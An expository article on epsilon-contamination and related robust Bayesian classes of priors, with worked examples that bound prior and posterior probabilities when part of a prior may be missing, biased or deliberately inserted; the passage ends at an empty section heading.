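# Epsilon-contamination and robust Bayesian bounds for a prior that may be corrupted

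## Priors, posteriors and the ways a prior can be wrong

Epsilon-contamination is a method for doing Bayesian statistics when the prior can be only partly trusted. A Bayesian agent, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program, starts with probabilities for a range of hypotheses, called its prior, and revises them as evidence comes in. An epsilon-contamination model gives that prior most of the weight, lets a different distribution take the remaining fraction ε (epsilon), and computes the lowest and highest revised probabilities that could result. Statisticians developed the method between the 1960s and the 1990s, mostly for analysts who were unsure of a prior they had chosen themselves. It is also relevant to the harder case of an agent whose beliefs someone has tampered with.

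### Bayes' rule and expected payoff

*Bayesian Inference with Partially Specified Priors*, a forum essay, describes a hypothetical test for a genetic sequence. The test gives the right result 99% of the time, for carriers and non-carriers alike. Suppose 1% of people carry the sequence and 10,000 people take the test. Of the 100 carriers, 99 test positive. Of the 9,900 non-carriers, 1%, or 99 people, test positive by mistake. So a person with a positive result has a 99 in 198 chance of being a carrier, or 50%.

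The 1% is the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the data under each hypothesis: a positive result has probability 99% if the person is a carrier and 1% if not. The 50% is the posterior, the probability after the data. Bayes' rule, in general form, is

posterior of H = (prior of H × likelihood of the data under H) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all hypotheses).

Working in odds is quicker when there are two hypotheses. The prior odds of being a carrier are 1 to 99, and a positive result is 99 times as probable for a carrier as for a non-carrier. Multiplying the prior odds by 99 gives even posterior odds.

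An agent uses probabilities to choose between acts. The expected payoff of an act is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a preventive treatment costs 1 unit and has a benefit of 10 for a carrier and none for a non-carrier. For the person with the positive result, treatment has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4, against 0 for doing nothing. Treatment is worth having whenever the probability of being a carrier is above 10%.

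In the essay's own version, the sequence is very rare, with a base rate below 0.001%. At exactly 0.001%, with everything else unchanged, a positive result raises the probability of being a carrier only to about 0.1%, and the treatment has an expected payoff of −0.99. Treatment becomes worth taking above a prior of roughly 0.11%. Someone who has looked up the base rate will know which side of that threshold they are on, but anyone else must supply a number, which can feel like guesswork, as the essay points out.

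### Three sources of error

The most familiar problem with a prior is rough elicitation. A person knows something about a quantity, but much less than a full probability distribution, and an analyst fills in the rest. *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval* (Sivaganesan, 1993) describes the usual practice, which is to pick a mathematically convenient distribution that matches a few features the person found easy to state.

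An example that the statistician James Berger used in 1985 shows how filling in the details an expert leaves out of a prior can affect the posterior. An expert thinks an unknown quantity is equally likely to be above or below 0 and has an even chance of lying between −1 and 1, with values steadily less probable the farther they are from 0. A normal curve with variance 2.19 fits these beliefs, and so does a Cauchy curve, which has much heavier tails. Suppose the quantity is then measured once, with an error variance of 1. If the measurement is 1, the posterior mean is 0.69 under the normal prior and 0.52 under the Cauchy, a difference few people would mind. If the measurement is 10, the posterior means are 6.87 and 9.80. This larger difference comes from the tails, which the expert never described and which whoever fitted the curve chose, perhaps without noticing.

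Errors of this kind are limited, however, if the expert's stated features are sound, because the wrong part of the prior must have those features too. It is also reasonable to exclude absurd shapes. Sivaganesan excludes them in another of Berger's examples, an intelligence test. The prior for a child's true score is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 15. The test has a standard deviation of 10, and the child scores 115. Sivaganesan lets a tenth of the prior be wrong but requires every candidate prior to have a single peak at 100 and its median there too. The posterior probability that the true score exceeds 100 then lies between 0.89 and 0.91, so an analyst could safely report "about 0.9".

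Systematic error is less forgiving. Here the person may state the prior perfectly, but the process that formed the beliefs was biased. Suppose the 1% in the genetic example came from the records of a clinic to which doctors refer patients with affected relatives. The figure rests on real counts, and it is far too high for a person picked off the street. Stating it more carefully won't help, and neither will asking a second doctor at the same clinic. It also becomes harder to justify limits on shape, because the features that an analyst would hold fixed, such as the peak and the median, came out of the same biased process as everything else. So the wrong part may be large and may lean heavily one way. What it usually lacks is aim. A referral pattern has no connection with the payoffs of a particular patient's decision, and if it does the most damage possible, that is bad luck. (Wishful thinking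 is an awkward exception, since there the bias does follow the payoffs.)

In hostile error, someone deliberately chooses part of the agent's beliefs to steer what it does, for instance by planting material in the data a learning system forms its beliefs from. Suppose the patient starts with the correct prior of 0.001%, and a seller of the treatment gains control of one hundredth of the patient's prior probability. Spreading that hundredth in the same proportions as the rest would change nothing, so the seller puts all of it on "carrier". The prior rises to about 1%, a positive test yields a posterior of 50% instead of the correct 0.1%, and the patient buys the treatment.

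Assuming smoothness and a single peak gives no protection against an opponent like this, since he has every reason to violate both assumptions. The contaminant, meaning the unknown distribution that fills the untrusted share, may be any distribution, including one concentrated on a single hypothesis. Only the size of the share is limited. The seller wants a sale and has no particular wish to make the patient as badly off as possible. An analysis that allows for the worst contaminant still covers him, but its bounds may be wider than necessary because it also guards against opponents who may not exist.

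### Why one prior is not enough

An agent can't express its doubts about a prior in the prior itself. For example, two people might both put their chance of being a carrier at 1%, one using a survey of a million people and the other making the number up. After a positive test, both arrive at 50% and compute the same expected payoff for treatment, even though only the first had evidence for the 1%.

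A natural fix is for the guesser to use a probability distribution over possible base rates, such as a probability of one half on 0.001% and one half on 2%. His estimate of the base rate would then move faster than the surveyor's if he saw other people's results. But for a single test, the two possibilities average to a prior of about 1%, so the posterior is still 50%. The half-and-half split is also a prior that he made up. Assigning equal probability to being a carrier and not being one doesn't represent ignorance either, because a 50% prior turns one positive result into a 99% posterior, which is a strong conclusion for someone who knows nothing about the base rate.

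The problem is worse when an adversary introduced the error. An agent can assign a probability to someone having tampered with its beliefs, but that probability is itself one of its beliefs, so the adversary may have set it low.

Robust Bayesian analysis, the field to which epsilon-contamination belongs, replaces the single prior with a set. The analyst collects the priors that she can't rule out, applies Bayes' rule to each, and reports the smallest and largest results, which are called the lower and upper probabilities of the event. If the patient is sure only that the base rate is between 0.5% and 2%, then after a positive test the probability of being a carrier is between 33% and 67%. Bose, in *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors*, gives the usual criterion that a conclusion is robust if the range is small. By that standard the patient's probability is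 not robust, but the decision to treat is, because the whole range is above the 10% at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If the patient had been unable to rule out a base rate of 0.001%, the range would have run from 0.1% to 67%, and the decision would have depended on which prior was used.

Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, starts from a passage in which Berger states the ideal that a good answer must be close to the Bayesian answer for every reasonable prior and every reasonable model of the data. This standard depends heavily on what counts as reasonable. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, distinguishes two readings of a set of priors. On the sensitivity reading, each member has to be a prior that someone could sensibly hold. On the collective reading, only the set as a whole has to be sensible, and individual members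 may look peculiar.

This matters when the contaminant can be any distribution. A prior that puts a tenth of its probability on one exact value is hard to defend as anyone's considered opinion, so an analyst worried about rough elicitation can reasonably exclude it. That reasoning doesn't apply if the worry is sabotage, since a saboteur might produce exactly that prior.

The 0.5% and the 2% are judgements, just as a single prior is, so it is fair to question them, and a badly chosen set can miss the truth. But a set is a weaker claim than any one of its members, so there are fewer ways for it to be wrong.

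### From bad data to bad priors

Doubts about exact probabilities are older than the mathematics for handling them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* begins its history with John Maynard Keynes, who in 1921 denied that practical judgement can attach a number to the probability of every argument. I. J. Good, a British statistician, brought this doubt into Bayesian statistics. *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (Good, 1950) included a section on a non-numerical theory, and an essay he published in 1962 treated a subjective probability as the measure of a non-measurable set. Mathematicians can bound the size of such a set from below and above but can't assign it a single size. Sivaganesan credits Good as the first to hold that prior information is usually vague and therefore calls for a class of priors.

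The contamination formula was originally a model of bad data. In 1964 Peter Huber studied how to estimate the centre of a batch of measurements when most of them follow a normal curve and a fraction ε, the gross errors, follow some unknown distribution. Suppose 950 readings scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and another 50 are recorded as 100 because of a misplaced decimal point. The average of all 1,000 is about 5, while the median moves by less than 0.1. Huber's best estimator under this model is a compromise between the two. It treats small deviations as the average does but limits the influence of large ones.

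A contaminated prior has the same formula as Huber's contaminated data, but ε means something different. In Huber's problem, ε is a share of many observations, and the 950 good readings help to show which 50 are bad. For a prior, ε is a share of belief, and the agent has only one prior, with no clean ones to compare it with. More data also has a different effect. If one reading in twenty is bad, a larger sample brings more bad readings, and the average stays near 5 however long the experiment runs. In the standard model of a contaminated prior, the data are clean and the error enters once, at the start, so further evidence usually reduces its effect. The modern interest in hostile error also began with contaminated data. *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023), a set of lecture slides, lists adversarial contamination among the current extensions of Huber's work.

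In 1973, as Sivaganesan recounts, Huber himself applied the model to priors and studied the range of a posterior probability when the contaminant may be any distribution. In Sivaganesan's account, Berger's 1984 essay laid the foundation of the robust Bayesian view. *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) treats ε as the amount of error an analyst deems possible in an elicited prior. It compares arbitrary contaminants with ones restricted in shape, but gives more space to using the data to pick one good prior from the class, so that the analyst again works with a single prior.

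Berger's 1994 survey, *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defined robust Bayesian analysis as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. Those inputs include the likelihood, but much of the research has concerned only the prior. Pericchi concentrates on the prior because it is, or at least appears to be, the weakest part of Bayesian reasoning, and because statisticians have other tools for a doubtful likelihood, such as model selection and hypothesis tests. He grants that imprecision in the likelihood typically matters more.

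The genetic test example supports his point. Suppose the test wrongly flags 5% of non-carriers, but the patient believes it flags 1%. With base rates from 0.5% to 2%, the correct posterior after a positive result ranges from 9% to 29%. The patient, who considered the prior carefully but not the test, reports 33% to 67%.

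## The epsilon-contamination class and what epsilon means

The patient in the genetic example made a set of priors by choosing two limits for one base rate. With thousands of hypotheses, choosing limits for each would be slow, and most of them would be guesses. The epsilon-contamination class needs only a base prior π0, the single prior that the agent starts from and partly trusts, and a number ε between 0 and 1. It contains every prior of the form

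π = (1−ε)π0 + εq,

where the contaminant q ranges over an allowed set of distributions. Some versions limit the shape of q, as Berger's and Sivaganesan's examples did, but the bounds are simplest when q may be any distribution at all. Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, lists two other names for the class with an arbitrary contaminant. "Gross error model" goes back to Huber's work of 1973. "Linear-vacuous mixture" is Walley's own term: the set of all distributions is vacuous, in that it says nothing about any event, and the class mixes it with π0 in fixed proportions.

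The contamination fraction ε is an upper bound on the share of the prior that is wrong, so the agent doesn't need to know the exact share. Suppose only 5% of the prior is wrong and the agent sets ε at 10%. The right prior is still in the class, because q can be an equal mix of π0 and whatever should replace the wrong 5%.

### Bounds before any data

Take an event A. A member of the class gives it probability (1−ε)π0(A) + εq(A). Everything here is fixed except q(A), which can be as low as 0, if the contaminant puts all its mass outside A, or as high as 1, if it puts all its mass inside. So

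lower probability of A = (1−ε)π0(A)

upper probability of A = (1−ε)π0(A) + ε.

If the patient's base prior gives 1% to being a carrier and ε is 10%, the range is 0.9% to 10.9%. The gap between the bounds is ε for every event except impossible ones, which keep probability 0, and certain ones, which keep probability 1, because the formulas don't apply to them. An event that could happen but has a base probability of zero doesn't count as impossible. Its upper probability is ε, because the contaminating distribution can put all its probability on that event.

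The upper probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can sum to more than 1. In a fair raffle with 1,000 tickets and ε at 10%, each ticket has an upper probability of winning of about 10.1%, so the upper probabilities sum to about 101 rather than 1. Each ticket's upper probability comes from a different prior, one that puts all of the untrusted 10% on that ticket.

The same reasoning works for an act with payoff u. Its expected payoff under a member of the class is (1−ε) times its expectation under π0 plus ε times its expectation under q. The worst contaminant puts all its mass on the hypothesis where the payoff is smallest, which gives

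lower expectation of u = (1−ε) × (expectation of u under π0) + ε × (minimum of u).

The upper expectation uses the maximum of u instead of the minimum. In the patient example, treatment was worth 9 to a carrier and −1 to anyone else. Without a test result, the expected value of treatment under the 1% base prior is −0.9. With ε at 10%, the lower expectation is 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.91, and the upper is 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.1 × 9 = 0.09. Treating untested people looks like a clear mistake under the base prior, but it is barely worthwhile under some priors in the class.

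The formula also shows that the method needs a limit on losses. If the payoff can fall without limit, the lower expectation is minus infinity for every ε above zero, however small.

These calculations are easy because the class has few corners, which are members that are not blends of other members. *Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions* (Cozman, 2013) uses the fact that the highest and lowest probabilities over a convex set of distributions occur at its corners. The corners of the contamination class are the priors whose contaminant puts all its probability on one hypothesis, so an agent with ten hypotheses has ten priors to check.

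### Something left out, or something put in

Two different problems lead to the formula (1−ε)π0 + εq, and it is easy to solve one while facing the other.

In the omission problem, the agent holds π0, but the right prior also includes an unknown share ε that the agent left out. The right prior therefore belongs to the epsilon-contamination class around π0, so the bounds above apply.

In the insertion problem, the contamination has already happened. The agent holds a mixture P of a clean prior C and a share ε of foreign mass q, so that P = (1−ε)C + εq, and it wants C back. Now the prior on the left of the equation is known and the base is not. For any event A,

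C(A) = (P(A) − εq(A)) ÷ (1−ε).

Since q(A) is at least 0, C(A) is at most P(A)/(1−ε). Since q(A) is at most 1, C(A) is at least (P(A)−ε)/(1−ε). Probabilities also stay between 0 and 1, so the bounds are

lower probability of A = max(0, (P(A)−ε)/(1−ε))

upper probability of A = min(1, P(A)/(1−ε)).

A prior C is a possible clean prior exactly when it satisfies the upper bound for every event. If C never exceeds P/(1−ε), then P − (1−ε)C is never negative and has total mass ε. Dividing it by ε gives a distribution q, and mixing q with C in proportions ε and 1−ε gives back the agent's prior P. Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2014), in *A contamination model for approximate stochastic order*, prove this equivalence and describe the possible clean priors as trimmings of P, made by removing up to a fraction ε of the mass from anywhere and scaling up the rest to sum to 1. They also point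 out that C can be a trimming of P without P being a trimming of C. This asymmetry is why the two problems have different answers.

This set of priors is called the pari-mutuel class, a name from horse racing. *Pari-mutuel probabilities as an uncertainty model*, by Montes, Miranda and Destercke, describes a bookmaker who believes that the fair price of a bet paying 1 if A happens is P(A). To make a profit, he charges (1+δ)P(A), where δ is his commission. If 1+δ equals 1/(1−ε), his prices, capped at 1, are the upper probabilities above. An ε of 10% corresponds to a commission of about 11%. The paper also shows that the price limits on single outcomes determine the whole class, and that an event's upper and lower probabilities never differ by more than δ.

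The example of the preventive treatment shows what happens if the agent solves the wrong problem. The seller controlled 1% of the patient's prior and used it to raise the probability of being a carrier from 0.001% to about 1%. Suppose the patient knows that someone may have inserted up to 1% of the prior, but not where. The pari-mutuel bounds are then 0.001% and 1.01%. The correct probability is exactly at the bottom of this range because the seller put his whole share on one hypothesis. A contamination class with the same ε around the corrupted prior would instead give a range of 0.99% to 1.99%, which excludes the correct probability and extends even further in the direction the seller wanted.

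### A one-in-a-million catastrophe

The difference is largest for events that are very unlikely under the held prior. Suppose an agent gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a million and sets ε at 1%.

If the agent may have left something out, the upper probability is 0.99 in a million plus an ε of 1%, or about 1%. That is ten thousand times the agent's own probability of one in a million. Almost all of it is ε, so starting from one in a billion would have given nearly the same answer.

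Suppose someone may have added foreign mass that makes up 1% of the prior, and the prior now gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a million. The upper probability is one in a million divided by 0.99, or about 1.01 in a million, because foreign mass lowers genuine probabilities only by displacing genuine mass, which here shrinks each of them by 1%. The catastrophe's original probability could also have been zero, since the whole one in a million might be foreign.

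If the catastrophe would cost a million units, its expected cost under the held prior is 1. The highest expected cost is about 10,001 in the omission problem and 1.01 in the insertion problem. Judged by these maximums, a precaution costing 100 units seems well worth taking in the omission problem but far too expensive in the insertion problem.

The insertion problem can also be the more severe of the two. Its lower expectation is the average that remains after deleting the ε of the held probability with the highest returns. *Certifying total-variation contamination by betting on trimmed kernel witnesses* (Inouzhe, 2026) notes that such extreme averages over trimmings are a standard measure of financial risk, called conditional value-at-risk. Suppose an investor gives a venture a 5% chance of returning 100, a 45% chance of returning 10 and a 50% chance of returning nothing, for an expected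 return of 9.5. With ε at 10%, the omission problem has a lower expectation of 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.55. In the insertion problem, the investor deletes the 5% chance of returning 100 and another 5% from the chance of returning 10. This leaves 40% on a return of 10 and 50% on nothing. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to 1 gives an expectation of 4 ÷ 0.9, or about 4.4.

An unlikely loss matters most when the agent may have overlooked something, and an unlikely gain matters most when somebody may have planted the idea of it. An investor who suspects that a promoter planted the idea of a hundredfold return has good reason to value the venture without that return.

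(Trimming also saves work. With ten hypotheses, the formula that Montes and colleagues derive allows a pari-mutuel class up to 1,260 corners, but the agent can find the worst expectation by sorting the payoffs and deleting from the top.)

### Which problem the agent has

When an expert states a rough prior, the usual worry is that it gives too little weight to something the expert forgot or never described. Berger and Berliner use the epsilon-contamination class in this setting.

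The contamination class fits imperfectly because it lets the right prior give an event a much higher probability than the held prior does, but not a much lower one, since no event can lose more than a fraction ε of its base probability. If an expert says 1% when the right figure is 0.001%, the class around the 1% covers the right figure only if ε is at least 99.9%. The clinic in the earlier example makes this kind of error, because its records overstate how common the genetic sequence is. Suppose the true rate is 0.001% and about one record in a hundred belongs to a carrier who is there only because a doctor made a referral. Those records add mass to an otherwise sound sample, so the pari-mutuel class with ε at 1% covers the true rate. The choice between the two classes depends on whether the error added mass or removed it, not on whether anyone intended it.

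An inserted belief is a pure case of the insertion problem only if the adversary can do nothing but insert. Huber's original model makes that assumption. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) describes his adversary as able to add contamination to the true distribution but not subtract from it. The assumption fits someone who can only submit records to a database, but not an employee who has permission to edit it.

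Suppose first that the adversary can only delete. He removes up to a share ε of the clean prior, and the agent's remaining probabilities scale up to sum to 1. The clean prior is then (1−ε) times the held prior plus ε times what he removed, which is the omission formula again. Deleting a hazard from the agent's beliefs therefore has the same effect as an expert forgetting to mention it, and the upper probability of the hazard is at least ε in both cases.

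If he can both delete and insert, the agent needs a larger set. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) writes the result as the original distribution, minus ε times one distribution, plus ε times another. The held and clean priors then differ by at most ε on any event. The largest such difference is called the total-variation distance, and the set of priors within distance ε of the held one is a total-variation ball:

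|π(A) − P(A)| ≤ ε for every event A.

Equivalently, Inouzhe describes two distributions as within ε of each other exactly when some common distribution is a trimming of both. For the one-in-a-million catastrophe, the range with ε at 1% is now from 0 to just over 1%. The pari-mutuel bound no longer offers any reassurance, because the adversary might have moved the probability mass of a real 1% risk to a harmless outcome. An agent should rely on the low figure only if it has reason to think that nobody could have removed probability mass.

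The table gives the ranges for four events with ε at 10%.

| Probability in the held prior | Something left out (contamination class) | Something put in (pari-mutuel class) | Possibly both (total-variation ball) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.9 in a million to 10% | 0 to 1.1 in a million | 0 to 10% |
| 1% | 0.9% to 10.9% | 0 to 1.1% | 0 to 11% |
| 50% | 45% to 55% | 44.4% to 55.6% | 40% to 60% |
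| 95% | 85.5% to 95.5% | 94.4% to 100% | 85% to 100% |

For an event with probability 1/2, the contamination and pari-mutuel classes give almost the same range, so an agent that tested its method only on such events could use the wrong class without noticing.

### Other classes of priors

The three classes in the table all belong to a family studied in *Nearly-Linear Uncertainty Measures* (Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig, 2019), in which the upper probability of an event A is linear in its base probability, b × π0(A) + c, capped at 1. Contamination has b = 1−ε and c = ε, the pari-mutuel class has b = 1/(1−ε) and c = 0, and the total-variation ball has b = 1 and c = ε. *Dilation properties of coherent Nearly-Linear models* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2021) treats c as a barrier, since every event that could happen has an upper probability of at least c. A barrier helps the bookmaker if selling a bet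 costs him a fixed amount. Pari-mutuel prices have no barrier, so on very unlikely horses they don't cover that cost, and he loses money on each of those bets whether or not the horse wins.

A mixture (1−ε)π0 + εq with q fixed in advance is an ordinary prior, although it has the same formula as contamination. It gives one posterior rather than a range. Suppose the patient puts 90% on a base rate of 0.001% and 10% on a clinic's figure of 2%. The prior for being a carrier is then about 0.2%, and a positive test raises it to about 17%. The posterior is also a mixture, in which the component that better predicted the data has more weight than it had in the prior, as the formula in Al-Labadi, Fazeli Asl and Wang (2019), *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence*, shows. Here the weight on the clinic's figure goes from 10% to about 25%. This is a sensible way to handle a specific rival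 opinion, but it doesn't protect against a q that nobody thought of.

Density-ratio classes limit relative odds. They come from DeRoberts and Hartigan (1981), in *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures*, who put a lower and an upper limit on prior weights that need not sum to 1. In the simplest case, the weight of each hypothesis lies between π0(θ) and k × π0(θ), and the agent then scales the weights to sum to 1. The condition on any two hypotheses θ and θ′ is

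π(θ)/π(θ′) ≤ k × π0(θ)/π0(θ′).

With k = 2 and a base rate of 1%, the prior for being a carrier lies between about 0.5% and 2%, the range the patient chose earlier. Updating on data multiplies both limits by the likelihood, so the factor k stays the same. A density-ratio class with k = 2 can at most double a hypothesis's odds, whereas an arbitrary contaminant can give probability ε to a hypothesis that had almost none. The density-ratio class therefore suits someone who trusts the list of hypotheses and their rough relative probabilities, but it is a poor choice for someone who may have missed a hypothesis.

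Density-bounded classes put the limits on the final probabilities:

l(θ) ≤ π(θ) ≤ u(θ), with π summing to 1.

For a finite list of hypotheses, the contamination class is the special case with a floor of (1−ε)π0(θ) and no ceiling below 1, and the pari-mutuel class is the special case with a ceiling of π0(θ)/(1−ε) and no floor above 0. An agent with better information can set different limits for different hypotheses, such as a tight ceiling where it has good records and a loose one where it has none, but it must then justify many numbers instead of one.

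Geometric contamination multiplies the two distributions where the usual class adds them:

π(θ) = c × π0(θ)^(1−ε) × q(θ)^ε,

where c is whatever constant makes the total 1. Al-Labadi and colleagues credit its first use in Bayesian robustness to Gelfand and Dey in 1991. Suppose π0 gives the catastrophe one in a million, q gives it an even chance, and ε is 1%. Ordinary contamination produces a prior of about 0.5%, while geometric contamination produces about 1.15 in a million, so a moderate dissenting opinion hardly registers. An extreme one takes over completely. If q puts all its mass on the catastrophe, every other hypothesis is multiplied by zero, and the catastrophe gets probability 1 however small ε is, provided it isn't zero. So geometric contamination gives useful bounds only if the agent can rule out extreme contaminants, and against a deliberate adversary it usually can't.

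## Bounds on posterior probabilities and expectations

The bounds so far apply before any data arrive. Suppose an agent's base prior gives a new machine a 0.95 probability of being safe, and the agent sets ε at 0.05. A warning light then comes on, which happens with probability 0.2 if the machine is safe and 0.8 if it is unsafe. Under the base prior, Bayes' rule gives a posterior probability of 0.19 ÷ 0.23, or about 0.826, that the machine is safe.

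The agent has to update every prior in the class, which gives a range of 0.698 to 0.834. Treating this posterior as a new base and applying the formulas for the prior would give 0.785 to 0.835. That range is wrong because the possible error is in the prior, and the warning light changes the weight of the error along with the weight of everything else.

### Huber's formula

Let L(θ) be the likelihood of the observed data under hypothesis θ. For an event A, let S(A) be the sum of π0(θ) × L(θ) over the hypotheses in A, and let m0 be the same sum over all hypotheses, which is the probability of the data under the base prior. Let M(A) be the highest likelihood of any hypothesis in A. The bounds are then

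upper posterior of A = [(1−ε)S(A) + εM(A)] ÷ [(1−ε)m0 + εM(A)]

lower posterior of A = (1−ε)S(A) ÷ [(1−ε)m0 + εM(not A)].

Walley gives both in an equivalent form, with everything divided by 1−ε, and traces the upper one to Huber's 1973 paper.

The posterior of A under the prior (1−ε)π0 + εq is the weight inside A divided by the total weight, where each hypothesis's weight is its prior probability times its likelihood. The base prior's contribution is fixed, so only the placement of q matters. Mass that q puts outside A can only lower the posterior of A, so the posterior is highest when all of q is inside A. Each unit of q's mass then adds an average of the likelihoods in A, which is largest when all of q is on the hypothesis in A that fits the data best. The same argument applied to "not A" gives the lower bound, with all of q on the best-fitting hypothesis outside A.

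With continuous quantities, the likelihood can be unbounded. For example, given one measurement from a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation, the likelihood grows without limit if the mean is set equal to the measurement and the standard deviation shrinks towards zero. If the likelihood is unbounded inside A, the upper posterior probability of A is 1 however small ε is, and if it is unbounded outside A, the lower posterior probability is 0.

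### The warning light

With two hypotheses, there are only two extreme priors to check. If all the free mass goes on "unsafe", the prior for "safe" is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. If it all goes on "safe", that prior is 0.9025 + 0.05 = 0.9525. We consider 10,000 machines in each case.

At the lower extreme, 9,025 machines are safe and 975 are unsafe. The light comes on for 1,805 of the safe ones and 780 of the unsafe ones, so the posterior for "safe" is 1,805 ÷ 2,585, or 0.698. At the upper extreme, 9,525 are safe and 475 are unsafe. The light comes on for 1,905 of the safe ones and 380 of the unsafe ones, so the posterior is 1,905 ÷ 2,285, or 0.834.

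The warning light widened the range from 5 percentage points to about 13.5. Nearly all of the new range is below the base posterior of 0.826, because a unit of free mass on "unsafe" counts four times as much after the warning as a unit on "safe". If the light had stayed off, the range would have been 0.974 to 0.988, much narrower than the original 5 points.

Now suppose that 0.95 and 0.05 are the probabilities in a held prior, of which 5% is foreign mass. The agent wants to know what its posterior would have been without that mass. Out of 10,000 units of held probability, 9,500 are on "safe" and 500 are on "unsafe", and the agent has to delete 500 units without knowing which ones are foreign. If all of them come from "unsafe", nothing is left there, and the posterior for "safe" is 1. If all of them come from "safe", 9,000 units remain on "safe" and 500 on "unsafe". Multiplying by the likelihoods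 gives 1,800 and 400, for a posterior of 1,800 ÷ 2,200, or about 0.818. (The agent doesn't need to scale the remaining units up to sum to 1, because that would change both sides in the same proportion.)

| | "Safe" before the light | "Safe" after the light |
|---|---|---|
| Single prior | 0.95 | 0.826 |
| Something left out | 0.9025 to 0.9525 | 0.698 to 0.834 |
| Something put in | 0.947 to 1 | 0.818 to 1 |
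| Possibly both | 0.90 to 1 | 0.692 to 1 |

The lower bounds of 0.698 and 0.818 differ because the two problems allow different priors for "unsafe". If the agent left something out, the right prior for "unsafe" could be as high as 9.75%, almost twice the base figure. If someone put something in, the right prior could be at most 500 ÷ 9,500, or about 5.3%, because "safe" already had nearly all the probability, so removing inserted mass from it raises the share on "unsafe" only slightly. The upper bounds differ because an insertion could account for all of the 5% on "unsafe", while correcting for an omission could lower that figure by at most a twentieth of its value.

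The same deletion works for any number of hypotheses. To find the lowest clean posterior of A, the agent removes a total of ε of the held prior probability from A, starting with the hypotheses that fit the data best, because each unit of their prior probability contributes the most to the posterior weight of A. To find the highest, it does the same outside A. The lower bound is 0 if A has a held prior probability of at most ε, and the upper bound is 1 if the hypotheses outside A do.

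Whether the agent should run the machine also depends on how bad an accident would be, but the choice of class matters even if we ignore payoffs. An agent that requires a probability of at least 0.8 for "safe" could run the machine under the insertion bounds but not under the omission bounds.

### The contaminant's share of the posterior

A mixed prior leads to a mixed posterior, as it did for the patient who combined two base rates. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) uses this to work out how far contamination can move a posterior. The weight on the posterior obtained from q alone is the contaminant's share:

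share = εm_q ÷ [(1−ε)m0 + εm_q],

where m_q is the probability of the data under q. This is Bayes' rule with the two components in place of hypotheses. The share is largest when q puts all its mass on the best-fitting hypothesis of all.

At the lower bound in the machine example, the light has probability 0.8 under q and 0.23 under the base prior. The contaminant's share therefore rises from 5% of the prior to 0.04 ÷ 0.2585, or about 15.5%, of the posterior. In the other 84.5%, the probability of "safe" is 0.826, so the lower bound is 0.845 × 0.826 = 0.698.

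This is also why an agent shouldn't apply the same ε again after each piece of evidence. Suppose a second warning light, independent of the first given the machine's condition, also comes on. The probability of both lights coming on is 0.04 if the machine is safe and 0.64 if not. Applying Huber's formula once to the original prior gives a range of about 0.37 to 0.56 for "safe". If the agent instead takes 0.826 as a new base prior with ε at 5%, it gets a lower bound of 0.48, which is too high because the contaminant may already have made up 15.5% of the posterior when the second light came on.

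The share grows much more when the data fit the base prior badly, as can happen in Berger's intelligence test, where the prior is centred on a true score of 100. Walley works out m0 for a normal prior and normal data. With ε at 10% and the free mass on a true score equal to the observed one, his formula leads to these figures.

| Observed score | Likelihood of the best-fitting true score, as a multiple of m0 | Contaminant's largest share of the posterior |
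|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 17% |
| 115 | 2.5 | 22% |
| 130 | 7.2 | 44% |
| 145 | 41 | 82% |
| 160 | 458 | 98% |

When the child scores 160, the agent that gave its base prior 90% weight may have a posterior that comes almost entirely from the contaminant. The probability that the child's true score is above 150 is about 15% under the base posterior, but it can range from 0.5% to 98%. The range is narrower when the child scores 115. The probability that the true score is above 100 is then 89% under the base posterior, with a range of 82% to 92%. With Sivaganesan's limits on the contaminant's shape, the range was 89% to 91%.

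The multiples in the table also give a compact version of the bounds. Let p be the base posterior of A, let k be ε ÷ (1−ε), and let r(A) be M(A) ÷ m0, the likelihood of the best hypothesis in A as a multiple of the probability of the data under the base prior. Then, as follows from another of Walley's formulas,

upper posterior of A = [p + k × r(A)] ÷ [1 + k × r(A)]

lower posterior of A = p ÷ [1 + k × r(not A)].

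Making an ordinary Bayesian analysis robust requires only two more numbers, the maximum likelihood among the hypotheses on each side of the question. The range of posterior probabilities can be wide even when the base posterior is very confident, if some hypothesis on the other side fits the data about as well as the hypotheses do on average under the base prior.

Walley discusses a clinical trial where this happens. Eleven patients received an experimental treatment, which succeeded every time, and one patient received the control treatment, which failed. If the base prior treats every pair of success rates as equally likely, the posterior probability that the control is at least as good is 1 in 91, or 1.1%. Walley thinks this conclusion is unreasonable when only one patient received the control. The single hypothesis that both treatments succeed 11 times in 12 gives the observed results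 a likelihood of 0.032, not far below the base prior's average of 0.042. With ε at 10%, putting the free mass on that hypothesis raises the probability that the control is at least as good from 1.1% to 8.9%. Walley uses an ε slightly above one half, which he needs for guarantees about long-run error rates, and gets an upper bound of 46.6%.

When the held prior already contains the foreign mass, the share is instead the fraction of the agent's present posterior that may be foreign. For example, a positive genetic test is 99% likely for a carrier and about 2% likely under the patient's whole corrupted prior. The seller's 1% of the prior therefore becomes about 50% of the posterior and accounts for practically all of the patient's belief in being a carrier.

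### Posterior expectations

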